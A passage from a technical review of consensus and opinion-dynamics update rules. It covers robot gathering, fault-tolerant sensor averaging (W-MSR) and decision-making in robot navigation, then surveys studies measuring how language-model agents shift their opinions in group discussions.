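Engineers who program a group of robots or sensors choose the update rule, so they don't have to find out how the members influence one another. They usually start with French-DeGroot averaging, which they call the linear consensus protocol. It takes little computation, and each member needs only its neighbours' values. But it can fail if robots lose sight of each other, if a member is faulty, or if the average of two good choices is a bad one. Engineers have changed the rule differently for each of these problems.

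### Keeping robots within sight

Suppose a group of robots has to gather in one place, and each robot sees only others within a distance r. If every robot moves to the average position of those it sees, itself included, the group follows the Hegselmann-Krause rule, with positions in place of opinions and r in place of ε. The group can therefore split, as the six agents spaced 0.2 apart did with ε = 0.2.

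In 1999, Hideki Ando and colleagues published a way to prevent this. Each robot draws a circle of diameter r around the midpoint between itself and each robot it sees, and never moves outside any of these circles. Two points in such a circle are never more than r apart, so two robots that see each other will still do so after both move. The robots do not have to communicate, because both can work out the same circle.

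The table shows plain averaging with this limit added, for six robots with the same spacing and r = 0.2. The limit makes no difference up to round 4.

| Round | Averaging alone | Averaging with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.23, 0.29, 0.42, 0.58, 0.71, 0.77 | 0.23, 0.29, 0.42, 0.58, 0.71, 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.31, 0.31, 0.38, 0.62, 0.69, 0.69 | 0.31, 0.31, 0.40, 0.60, 0.69, 0.69 |
| 6 | three at 0.33, three at 0.67 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.41, 0.59, 0.66, 0.66 |
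| 8 | no change | 0.38, 0.38, 0.43, 0.57, 0.62, 0.62 |
| 10 | no change | all at 0.50 |

The limit takes effect only in round 5, when it stops the two middle robots at 0.40 and 0.60. They are then exactly 0.2 apart, so real robots, which measure distances with some error, would need a safety margin. Ando and colleagues proved that the robots converge on a single point for a version in which each robot heads for the centre of the smallest circle around all the robots it sees, instead of their average position.

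Meng Ji and Magnus Egerstedt took a different approach in 2007, for robots that move continuously. They made the pull between two robots grow without limit as the distance ℓ between them approaches r. One suitable weight is

(2r - ℓ)/(r - ℓ)²

With r = 1, the weight is 6 at a distance of 0.5 and 110 at a distance of 0.9. It keeps growing as the distance approaches r, whereas in bounded confidence influence drops to zero at the edge of the range. No link can reach length r, because its energy, ℓ²/(r - ℓ), would become infinite and the robots' movements never increase the total energy. This assumes that robots can move as fast as the formula requires, which real motors cannot always do. Neither method can unite a group that is already split at the start.

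### Filtering out faulty members

A faulty sensor that always reports the same wrong value acts like an agent who listens to nobody, and under plain averaging it eventually brings the whole network to that value. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, study a rule called W-MSR (Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced) that prevents this. The engineer first chooses F, the number of faulty neighbours each agent should tolerate. In every round, an agent drops the F highest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F lowest values below its own, then averages the rest with its own value.

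In the five-agent example, suppose all the agents are sensors connected to one another, the one at 1.0 is stuck, and F is 1. The sensor at 0.4 drops the values 1.0 and 0 and moves to the average of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, which is 0.467. The table shows the four working sensors.

| Round | Plain averaging | W-MSR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80 | 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80 |
| 1 | all at 0.48 | 0.350, and three at 0.467 |
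| 2 | all at 0.58 | 0.438, and three at 0.467 |
| 3 | all at 0.67 | 0.459, and three at 0.467 |
| Limit | all at 1.0 | all at 0.467 |

W-MSR does not identify the faulty sensor. The sensor at 0.4 also dropped 0, which came from a working sensor, and the final value is not the working sensors' initial average of 0.35. The rule guarantees only that the result lies between the lowest and highest initial values of the working sensors. A faulty value above all the working ones could survive the filter only if the agent had dropped F other values at least as high. Those values would also be faulty, so the agent would have more than the F faulty neighbours the rule allows for. LeBlanc and colleagues consider this guarantee good enough if the working sensors' readings are close together.

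Agreement also depends on the network. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) states that W-MSR succeeds if the network is (2F+1)-robust and no working agent has more than F faulty neighbours. While the working agents disagree, those with the highest value and those with the lowest form two separate groups, so at least one of these agents has at least 2F+1 neighbours outside its group. At most F of those neighbours are faulty and the filter drops at most F more, so the agent still uses at least one working neighbour's value, which moves its own value away from the extreme.

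When F = 0, W-MSR is plain averaging and the condition is 1-robustness. According to *Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents* (2020), this is the same as the French-DeGroot condition that some agent's influence reaches all the others.

Sensors using W-MSR can fail to agree even when their network has many links. Suppose ten sensors form two groups of five, and each sensor is linked to every other sensor in its own group and to one partner in the other. One group reads 20 degrees and the other 21. With F = 1, every sensor drops its partner's value, so no sensor ever changes its value, even though none is faulty. Disconnecting this network would require removing five sensors. LeBlanc and colleagues note that methods whose agents have more information about the whole network can tolerate F faulty members if disconnecting the network requires removing at least 2F+1, so here they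 could tolerate two. W-MSR needs more links because its agents have only their neighbours' values.

The robustness condition also sets a minimum network size. Dividing the agents into two halves shows that no network with fewer than 4F+1 agents can be (2F+1)-robust, so tolerating one faulty agent takes at least five agents and tolerating two takes at least nine. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) adds that for every F above zero, some 2F-robust networks fail. A weaker condition is enough if at most F agents in the entire network are faulty and each faulty agent sends the same value to all its neighbours. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives the exact requirement, (F+1, F+1)-robustness, which three fully connected agents meet for F = 1.

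W-MSR filters by rank, whereas a confidence bound filters by distance, which a faulty sensor can exploit. Suppose four working sensors agree on 0.40 and a fifth always reports a value 0.1 above theirs. If the confidence bound is larger than 0.1, the four move up by 0.02 in every round and never stop. Under W-MSR they do not move, because the faulty value is always the highest and they drop it. W-MSR also needs no assumption about how far apart the working sensors' readings can be. However, a confidence bound excludes any number of faulty sensors as long as their values are far enough away. W-MSR with F = 1 fails if two sensors are stuck at 1.0, because it discards only one of the two values in each round.

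### When compromise is the wrong answer

Two robots that meet head-on must each go left or right. If one leans left and the other leans right by the same amount, averaging moves both to neutral, and they drive straight at each other. Anastasia Bizyaeva, Alessio Franci and Naomi Leonard developed nonlinear opinion dynamics, a rule that makes the neutral position unstable when a decision becomes urgent:

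dz_i/dt = -d z_i + u tanh(α z_i + γ Σ z_k) + b

As in the reinforcement model of Baumann and colleagues, the sign of z_i shows which option agent i prefers, its size shows how strongly, and the first term pulls the opinion back to neutral. The attention u scales the agent's response to its own current opinion, weighted by α, and to the opinions of others, weighted by γ. The bias b is a built-in preference. The function tanh again limits how strong opinions can get.

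For an agent on its own with no bias, tanh(αz) is almost equal to αz near neutral, so the rule reduces to

dz/dt ≈ (uα - d) z

If u is below d/α, a small leaning fades away. Above that critical value, the leaning grows until tanh levels off, and the agent settles on one side. With d = α = 1, the agent returns to neutral at u = 0.9, but at u = 1.5 it ends at about 1.29 or -1.29. An opinion of exactly zero would stay at zero, but any slight disturbance would start the growth. This change from one stable state to two is a pitchfork bifurcation.

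When two agents influence each other, the sign of γ determines whether they choose the same option. Adding and subtracting their equations near neutral shows that a shared leaning grows once attention u exceeds d/(α+γ), while a difference between them grows once u exceeds d/(α-γ). With d = α = 1 and γ = 0.5, these thresholds are 0.67 and 2, so as attention rises, the agents agree long before they could settle on opposite options. With γ = -0.5 the thresholds swap, and the agents choose different options first. A negative γ works much like a hostile tie, except that the difference between their opinions stays bounded.

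The useful sign of the coupling γ depends on the task. Two aircraft on a collision course pass safely if each turns to its own right, so they need to agree. *Integrating Opinion Dynamics into Safety Control for Decentralized Airplane Encounter Resolution* (2025) uses the rule for this choice and raises attention as the aircraft come closer to blocking each other. Two cars approaching a toll station do better if they choose different booths. In *Emergent Coordination through Game-Induced Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics*, Hu, Nakamura and colleagues (2023) calculate each car's costs for all four combinations of booths and derive the coupling from how these costs change with both cars' opinions. If sharing a booth has a high cost, γ is negative.

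### Robots among people

Cathcart, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, tested the rule on a wheeled robot. The robot uses a person's walking direction to estimate which side they prefer, so it needs no model of human behaviour. Its attention rises as somebody approaches. In one set of trials the critical value of attention was 1, which, according to the formula, is reached when a person walking straight at the robot is about 6.3 metres away.

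Another 90 trials were head-on encounters. The person walked straight ahead, bore left or bore right, as instructed, and the robot had a bias to the left, a bias to the right or none. An unbiased robot always picked a side, and it went left about as often as right when the person walked straight at it. A robot whose bias conflicted with the person's choice first turned in the direction of its bias, then adapted to the person. In half the trials the robot could turn up to 45 degrees away from its goal, and in the other half up to 30. The larger limit made its path at least 4% longer on average but generally kept it further from the person.

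These head-on trials provide little evidence about the threshold because the person started only 6.1 metres away and, with the settings used, the robot's attention passed the critical value almost immediately. The theory also guarantees only that the robot makes a decision. Cathcart and colleagues acknowledge that a robot could decide in time and still collide if it turns too little.

A robot can also form an opinion about how cooperative a person or robot it meets is. ORCA, a widely used collision-avoidance method, assumes that each party does half the work of getting out of the way, which is dangerous if the other party does nothing. In *AVOCADO* (Martinez-Baselga, Sebastián and colleagues, 2024), the robot compares the other party's change of velocity with the change needed to avoid a collision. From this it estimates the other party's share of the work and does the rest itself. In 33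 experiments with 19 pedestrians overall, three robots using this method shared a six-by-six-metre space with up to three pedestrians at a time. The pedestrians had a start and a goal but no instructions on how to treat the robots.

In simulated head-on encounters, a robot that started out expecting no cooperation collided with a cooperative one, and a robot that started out expecting a lot of cooperation collided with an agent that ignored it. A neutral starting assumption avoided both collisions.

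Martinez-Baselga and colleagues also derive a critical level of attention, which is 1/a without bias, where a is the weight on the robot's own present opinion. Attention in their model never exceeds 1, and the simulations that vary a use values between 0.1 and 0.9, so attention cannot reach the critical level in them. The robot's opinion must therefore be following the evidence about the other's behaviour, without any tipping point.

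A robot may have more than two options. In *Spatially-invariant opinion dynamics on the circle*, Amorim, Bizyaeva and colleagues (2024) simulate a robot surrounded by a ring of people. The robot has an opinion about every direction in which it could leave. Opinions about nearby directions strengthen each other and opinions about distant ones weaken each other, so only one preferred direction can emerge. When two gaps between people were equally wide, the robot still chose one. It kept to its choice when that gap narrowed slightly and switched when it narrowed a lot.

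### Corridors and congested spaces

In a narrow corridor, robots have to agree on who goes first. In *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors*, Alghamdi and Park (2025) give each robot an opinion about every possible passing order. There are 2 orders for two robots and 24 for four. The robots do not communicate. Each one works out the paths the others would take under each order and compares these with their actual movements.

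In simulations with two to four robots and at least 40 trials per scenario, every robot reached its destination in close to 100% of trials. The same was true when each robot considered only one other at a time. When robots treated all the others as fixed obstacles, every trial failed. A bias can also make the outcome fairer. In one scenario with three robots, a particular robot passed second in 10% of trials without a bias and in every trial with one, so with the bias it never had to wait for both of the others. The method requires each robot to know where the others are going, and Alghamdi and Park tuned its settings by trial and error.

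*Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) removes the need to know destinations. The robots keep to their planned paths and change only their speed. A robot speeds up when its opinion is positive and slows down when it is negative. Each robot observes the positions and velocities of those nearby, and predicts where paths will cross and which robot will get there first. If it predicts that it will arrive first, its opinion rises and it speeds up, which makes it even more likely to arrive first.

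This feedback makes indecision unstable in the same way as before, but the critical value now applies to the largest eigenvalue of the matrix describing how each robot's change of speed affects every robot's evidence. Sinhmar and colleagues prove that the pattern that grows always has some robots speeding up while others slow down, so the group divides into robots that go first and robots that wait.

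They ran 250 simulations, 50 each with 4, 8, 12, 24 and 32 robots. Every robot reached its goal, and no two came closer than the safety distance. None of the other methods they tested, including ORCA, came near this success rate. They also tested six real robots, tracked by a motion-capture system. The robots cross safely, but their order is hard to predict. In two runs of the same crossing, their starting positions differed by at most 2.5 centimetres, yet the robot that went first in one run went last in the other.

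The proof guarantees that groups of any finite size clear conflicts in finite time without collisions, provided that robots sense each other from far enough away, respond quickly enough and can resolve the conflict by changing speed alone. The last condition excludes head-on encounters, which Sinhmar and colleagues leave to a separate path planner. Every robot must also cooperate and use the same controller, so the guarantee does not yet extend to spaces that robots share with people.

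## Which update rule language-model agents follow

The rule by which one language model responds to another's opinion is a by-product of training, unlike the rules engineers write for robots. Researchers therefore have to measure it, as they do with people. Language models are easier to test than people because an experimenter can give the same model any starting opinion and repeat an exchange thousands of times.

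### Measuring a rule

In the basic experiment, researchers give a model an opinion, show it a peer's and record its new one. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026), each test began with a chat history in which the model appeared to have already given a claim a probability, such as 20%. A simulated user then passed on a peer's figure, and the model answered again. The model's starting figure and the peer's figure each took seven values from 5% to 95%. The tests used 45 claims (some true, some false and some unsettled) and four wordings of the peer's message. Dhayalkar also ran tests without a peer message to see how far a model moves by itself. In all, Dhayalkar ran 73,080 tests on eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

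If a model's opinion moves from 0.20 to 0.35 after receiving a peer's opinion of 0.80, it has closed 0.15 of the 0.60 gap between them, so its peer weight in that exchange is 0.25.

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, keeps the model's own opinion fixed, varies the peer's, and calculates how much the model's answer changes for each point the peer's opinion moves. This gives the same peer weight as the first method if only the peer moves the model. If the model also drifts by itself, the two weights can differ, even in sign.

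Other researchers let several agents talk and look for the rule that best fits the whole discussion, but this requires turning messages into numbers, which adds errors. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), when putting opinions into words, GPT models exaggerated them in both directions, a Llama model shifted them all downwards, and a Claude model exaggerated mainly the negative ones. Reading the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer avoids this problem, but companies often do not make those probabilities fully available.

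### The model's own opinion

An early experiment showed that language models bring opinions of their own to a discussion. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2023), Chuang, Goyal and colleagues gave ten GPT-3.5 agents different personas and starting opinions spread evenly from -2 to 2. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another read it and responded. All 15 topics, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy, had a known answer.

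When the agents discussed a false statement, their mean opinion fell from 0 to -1.33 and the standard deviation fell from 1.49 to 0.60. When the statement was true, the mean rose only to 0.52. Agents told to dismiss anything that contradicted their beliefs stayed much further apart, with standard deviations of 1.24 and 1.52.

In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) separated this drift from the effect of the conversation. Two agents argued for five rounds about one of 12 topics, from vaccination to whether pizza is better than sushi. Whatever their starting opinions, they usually moved towards the same point, mostly in the first round. That point was often close to the model bias, which is the opinion the model gave on the topic when asked without an assigned stance.

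Brockers and colleagues gave the agents every statement in both its original and negated form, to distinguish opinions from a general tendency to agree. Llama 3.1 8B tended to agree with both versions, while Qwen 2.5 7B tended to disagree with both. In the four smaller models, model bias explained more of the change in opinion than the other agent's influence did. In GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the other agent's influence was at least as strong as model bias, but their opinions also changed least overall.

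Training can change the model bias. Brockers and colleagues trained versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, using messages with a different level of agreement for each version. The version trained on strong disagreement drifted towards a negative opinion, which no model without this training did.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tested larger groups. Thirty agents posted arguments about climate change, vaccines or gun control on randomly generated networks. The researchers scored each post from -1 to 1 and compared eight rules on discussions that they had not used for fitting. The fullest rule, apart from a term that favours similar peers, was

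x_i(t+1) = s x_i(t) + p × (mean of peers' opinions) + k x_i(0) + m b

where b is the model bias and the weights s, p, k and m add up to 1. With m = 0 this is a form of the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. The last term has the same form as the pull towards the truth in Hegselmann and Krause's truth-seeking model, except that b need not be true.

Adding model bias cut the accumulated error in the group's mean opinion by up to 88%. Stubbornness and extra weight for similar peers made almost no difference. The improvement was largest for Llama 3.1 (81% to 88%) and smallest for Qwen 3 (56% to 66%). Gemma 3 fell in between, except on climate change, where plain averaging already fitted well and the extra term made the prediction slightly worse. These are the fitted values:

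| Language model | Topic | Weight on peers (p) | Weight on initial opinion (k) | Weight on model bias (m) | Model bias (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | climate | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| | gun control | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| | vaccines | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 | climate | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| | gun control | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| | vaccines | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
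| Qwen 3 | climate | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| | gun control | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| | vaccines | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The remaining weight, between 0.60 and 0.70, is on the agent's own current opinion. This weight depends partly on the length of the time step the researchers chose, since an agent that did not post during a step kept its previous score.

Agents with a shared model bias come to agree even if they ignore each other. The table below applies weights close to those of Qwen 3 on climate change to the five-agent example, with a model bias of 0.9 on the scale from 0 to 1. In the second column, each agent puts a weight of 0.7 on its own opinion, 0.1 on the group's mean and 0.2 on the model bias. In the third, each agent ignores the group and puts 0.8 on its own opinion and 0.2 on the model bias.

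| Round | Agents who hear each other | Agents on their own | Mean in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80, 1.00 | 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80, 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.23, 0.37, 0.51, 0.79, 0.93 | 0.18, 0.34, 0.50, 0.82, 0.98 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.68, 0.72, 0.75, 0.82, 0.85 | 0.61, 0.67, 0.74, 0.87, 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.84, 0.85, 0.85, 0.86, 0.87 | 0.80, 0.82, 0.85, 0.89, 0.91 | 0.85 |

The agents converge faster when they hear each other, but their mean opinion is the same either way. Agreement in a group of language models is therefore weak evidence that the agents influenced each other. In some of Probine and colleagues' tests, a rule with no peer influence gave the best predictions.

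Probine and colleagues note that the fitted bias may reflect the prompts, the typical language of a topic and the scoring method as well as the model's opinion. For example, until an agent first posted, they scored its initialisation prompt instead. If posts generally score higher than prompts, the difference would appear as drift in the fit.

### Telling model bias from averaging

Yang's test avoids some of these problems by starting groups of the same model at different mean opinions. If the agents average, a group that starts 10 points higher also ends 10 points higher. If model bias determines the outcome, every group ends in the same place. In between,

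final mean = (1 - κ) × initial mean + κ × model bias

where κ is the share of the outcome that comes from the model. When agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 discussed whether the Earth is flat on a scale from 0 to 100, κ was close to 1. The groups started at 48 on average, and the model asked alone answered about 2, so their mean should have fallen by 46 points. It fell by 46.2.

The next table gives the average change in the group's mean for some of the claims.

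| Claim | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | +0.7 | -0.7 | +0.4 | -0.2 |
| Social media | -0.2 | -1.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Vaccines are harmful | -6.5 | -28.3 | -26.6 | -0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | -18.4 | -46.2 | -46.1 | -0.2 |

Opinions about the flat Earth can hardly fall below zero, so the end of the scale might have distorted the result. Yang therefore also used questions with answers nearer the middle of the scale, such as the share of the Earth's surface covered by water, which is 71%. Groups based on Qwen 3.7 Max ended at the same answer whether they started at 15 or at 90, and those based on Claude and GPT-5.5 nearly did. DeepSeek and Gemini groups kept their starting mean, even if it was badly wrong.

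Yang concludes that the "inherent bias" towards accurate information reported by Chuang and colleagues mixes averaging on debatable questions with model bias on settled ones, and that it varies between models. The variation between models is well supported. The claim that the bias mixes two effects limits how far the 2023 result extends but does not overturn it, because Chuang and colleagues used only topics with a known answer. Yang also tested newer models, so the results do not show how the original GPT-3.5 agents behaved.

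Yang's results conflict more sharply with those of Probine and colleagues, who found a strong bias on gun control, certainly a debatable topic. Their agents were smaller models that exchanged arguments, while Yang's test used numbers. A model that sees only numbers may calculate an average, whereas one that writes an argument draws on what it has learned about the topic. Because the studies differ in both model size and the use of arguments or numbers, we cannot tell from them which difference matters.

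### One peer and several

Yang's peer weights for five leading models of mid-2026 range from 0.15 to 0.43 when a single peer states a number. The weights stayed the same when Yang reworded the prompt, and nearly the same when the number did not come from a peer (for DeepSeek in this comparison, 0.47 from a peer and 0.50 otherwise). They therefore seem to measure how a model treats a piece of evidence, regardless of its source.

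These weights do not predict how a group behaves. Yang measured how strongly five peers who wrote out their views pulled each model towards them, then ran discussions between six agents who all saw each other's messages:

| Language model | Peer weight, one peer with a number | Pull of a group writing text | Final spread of opinions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |
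| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | about 0.01 | 59 to 76 |

Only the two models least influenced by a single peer reached agreement in groups. The message format partly explains this. When the single peer wrote an argument instead of a number, the weight the model gave that peer rose from 0.18 to 0.35 for GPT-5.5 and fell from 0.43 to 0.27 for DeepSeek. But even with written messages, DeepSeek responded to one peer and hardly at all to five.

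None of the classical rules allows five peers with the same opinion to move an agent less than one of them would. Under French-DeGroot, Friedkin-Johnsen and bounded confidence, an agent adds up or averages the pulls of its peers. Yang suggests that models may treat a unanimous group differently from an individual, but did not test this directly.

Across 16 models, including 11 with publicly available weights, those with a stronger group pull tended to end with a smaller spread of opinions (correlation -0.70). Mixtral 8x22B was an exception, with a strong group pull but lasting disagreement. There is weaker evidence that one-to-one and group influence run in opposite directions, and this pattern could be due to chance.

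Other models respond more to a group than to an individual. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 agents debate in pairs whether a ship is still the same after its crew has replaced every part. Agents based on Gemma 3 4B hardly changed their opinions until the researchers told them what all their neighbours thought. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) finds that interaction can strengthen a model's individual preferences, create new ones or reverse them. These effects do not grow in proportion to group size, so designers cannot rely on a test with two agents to predict how 50 will behave.

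Peer weights can also change during a discussion. In Brockers and colleagues' fits, peer influence faded within a few rounds. Fading influence can leave agents in permanent disagreement even if they are not attached to their first opinions. For example, if two agents start with a peer weight of 0.2 that halves every round, the gap between them shrinks to 60% of its initial size, then 48%, then 43%, and never falls below 39%.

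### Movement away from peers

Dhayalkar's measurements seem to show frequent repulsion. Between 5% and 24% of peer weights were negative, depending on the model, and in many updates the agent's new opinion fell outside the range between its previous opinion and the peer's.

| Language model | Updates that left the range | Those that also went against the model's own drift | Negative peer weights |
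|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 68% | 38% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47% | 10% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 22% | 9% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38% | 13% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34% | 8% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 5% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 4% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 9% | 5% |

Yang, by contrast, found that when an agent with a strong opinion met a hostile peer, it moved towards the peer or stayed where it was, in all five models.

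Dhayalkar's method of calculating peer weights probably explains more of the difference than model size does, because it counts a model's own drift as a response to the peer. Size may explain part of it, since Dhayalkar's largest model has 9 billion parameters, but Yang found ordinary positive peer weights between 0.25 and 0.34 for all the open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

Suppose an agent at 0.5 hears a peer at 0.2. It moves a tenth of the way towards the peer, which is 0.03 down, and three tenths of the way towards a model bias of 0.95, which is 0.135 up. It ends at 0.605. Dividing its movement by its distance from the peer gives a peer weight of -0.35, although the peer attracted it. If the peer had been at 0.8, the agent would have ended at 0.665. Yang's method compares the two results. The peer's opinions differ by 0.6 and the agent's final opinions differ by 0.06,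 which gives the correct peer weight of 0.1.

The table supports this reading. For Llama 3.1 8B, nine in ten of the updates that left the range went in the direction the model drifts anyway. The share of updates that left the range is also high because the agent and the peer had the same opinion in one test out of seven, so almost any movement in those tests counted as leaving.

More than half of the smallest model's updates outside the range went against its drift, so drift does not explain every such update. In discussions between 12 real agents, the gap between the highest and lowest opinions widened in 6% to 26% of rounds, depending on the model. If all agents followed Probine and colleagues' rule with the same weights and the same model bias, this gap would normally shrink, since everyone would move towards the same point. Some of the widening could come from repulsion, from drift that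 depends on the agent's current opinion, or from small irregular movements among agents who already nearly agree.

Cau and colleagues built repulsion into their simulations, so the results cannot show which update rule language-model agents follow. Each agent had to accept, reject or ignore the other's argument, and rejecting it automatically moved the agent's opinion one step away from the other's, even though a model might well reject an argument and keep its opinion.

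### Assigned stances and first answers

Studies also disagree about whether language-model agents are stubborn. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, conclude that most of their agents largely follow the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. Five agents discussed "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds. The researchers chose a fictional person so that the models would have no opinion of their own, and measured how positive each message was. Average stubbornness ranged from 0.02 for Mistral Large to 0.18 for GPT-4o mini.

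This is weak evidence that the agents were attached to their first opinions. In the Friedkin-Johnsen version of the experiment, the agents' first messages stayed in their prompts throughout. The fitted rule had no term for model bias, so a drift towards a friendly view of Noah, for example, could have distorted the other weights. The fit was also judged on the same discussions used to estimate the weights. DeepSeek V3 had by far the smallest errors, but errors can also be small because opinions barely moved.

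Probine and colleagues included both terms and found a weight of at most 0.04 on the initial opinion, even though their prompts repeated the stance each agent had been given. Yang found a weight of at most 0.08 for Claude and GPT-5.5, whose next opinion depended mainly on their present one. The other three models' opinions changed too little for Yang to separate the effects of their initial and present opinions.

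Even a small weight can add up when it applies in every round. In Probine and colleagues' fit for Llama 3.1 on gun control, the weight is 0.04 on the initial opinion, 0.29 on the model bias and almost nothing on peers. An agent that follows this rule ends about 12% of the way from the model bias of 0.85 towards its initial opinion. Agents that started at -1 and 1 would finish at 0.63 and 0.87, so they would still differ slightly, but the first would have changed sides.

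The picture changes if agents choose their own first answers. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026), three agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms and gave probabilities for the most likely candidates. They then revised their answers over five rounds, each after seeing one other agent's. Pokharel and Dantu fitted the rule

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + α(x_j(t) - x_i(t)) + β_i(b_i - x_i(t))

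where b_i is a hidden anchor, estimated from the discussion. It plays the part of the model bias but can differ between agents. If the anchor equals the agent's first answer, the rule is a form of Friedkin-Johnsen.

With Llama 3.1 70B, the probability that agents gave to the correct disease often rose above every agent's first estimate. In one run on Covid, it rose from 0.60 to 0.93. An anchor outside the range of first estimates can produce this rise, but averaging and stubbornness cannot. Pokharel and Dantu estimated the anchors from two runs of each case and used them to predict a third run. In the scores below, 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means one no better than predicting the average change.

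| Language model | Runs that left the initial range by more than 0.10 | French-DeGroot | Friedkin-Johnsen | Hidden anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 23% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 27% | 0.13 | 0.12 | -0.94 |

Only the Llama result held in new runs. Pokharel and Dantu interpret the gpt-oss result as attachment to the agents' own first answers, because the estimated anchors were close to those answers. But plain averaging predicted new runs just as well as the anchored rule, and neither rule predicted them accurately. The anchors also don't indicate which diagnosis is correct. Llama's groups reached the correct diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for the other two models.

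If nobody assigns an agent a stance, its first answer is usually close to its model bias. The terms k x_i(0) and m b then pull its opinion toward nearly the same value, so no amount of data from such discussions can separate them. This may be why agents look stubborn in some experiments and not in others, since they return to the opinion they would have given anyway and drift away from an assigned stance that differs from it. To distinguish the two effects, researchers have to assign stances far from the model bias. The same problem could affect other fits of the Friedkin-Johnsen rule to small groups, such as the one by Abedini and colleagues (2026).

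### What the network changes

The claim in the title *Network Topology Does Not Matter* holds for one outcome, the final mean opinion. Dhayalkar turned the measured responses into a formula and simulated 10,000 agents on 27 networks, some densely connected and others split into separate parts. The network's connectivity explained none of the variation in the final mean opinion. In the discussions between 12 real agents, changing the network moved the final mean on false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the language model moved it by up to 0.82.

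The wording of messages also mattered more than the network. Simulated groups based on Qwen 2.5 3B ended at 0.30 when messages were assertive and at 0.61 when they were hedged. Groups based on four of the eight models came to believe the false claims. Two of these four, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, drifted slightly downwards on false claims when Dhayalkar averaged over all starting opinions, but their groups rose. The average drift is therefore not enough to predict where a group ends up, and the drift at the opinions its members hold matters more.

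Under Probine and colleagues' rule, the network can affect disagreement without affecting the mean opinion. If all agents are equally influential, peer influence cancels out in the group average. If the small weight on initial opinions is also ignored, the distance between the mean and the model bias shrinks by a share m each round, whoever is linked to whom. The gap between two camps also shrinks by m each round if they never meet, but by m + p if everybody hears everybody. With m = 0.2 and p = 0.1, separate camps keep 11% of their initial gap after ten rounds, and connected camps keep 3%. Without model bias, separate camps would never come closer, while connected camps would still reduce the gap to 35% over the same period.

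In Yang's discussions, Claude and GPT-5.5 agents disagreed less when they heard more of the others. The final spread was about 35 points when each of six agents heard two others, about 8 when each heard four, and less than 5 when each heard all five. These discussions lasted only four rounds, so the agents with few contacts might have agreed later. Agents using the other three models stayed far apart on every network.

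The network can also change the mean opinion if its ties depend on agents' opinions. Cau and colleagues started 90 agents based on Llama 3.2 3B at "strongly disagree" and ten at "strongly agree". Most of the population moved to agreement when agents had ties only to the other side, but the majority kept its opinion when agents had ties only to their own side. In the first case, the ten agents who started in agreement were also the best connected, because everyone in the majority needed a tie to one of them. The study used only one network for each level of separation, so chance features of those networks may also have affected the results. Dhayalkar varied the number and arrangement of ties, but did not place agents in the network according to their opinions.

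Model bias also limits what a few determined agents can achieve. Under French-DeGroot, a single agent who never moves can win over the whole group. But if the others have a model bias, and a fraction f of the agents each one hears never move, they end at a point between that bias and the determined agents' opinion. The share of the determined agents in that point is

pf / (pf + m)

With p = 0.1, m = 0.2 and f = 0.1, this is about 5%. In Dhayalkar's simulations, fixing a tenth of the agents at 0.95 likewise moved the final mean by at most 0.15.

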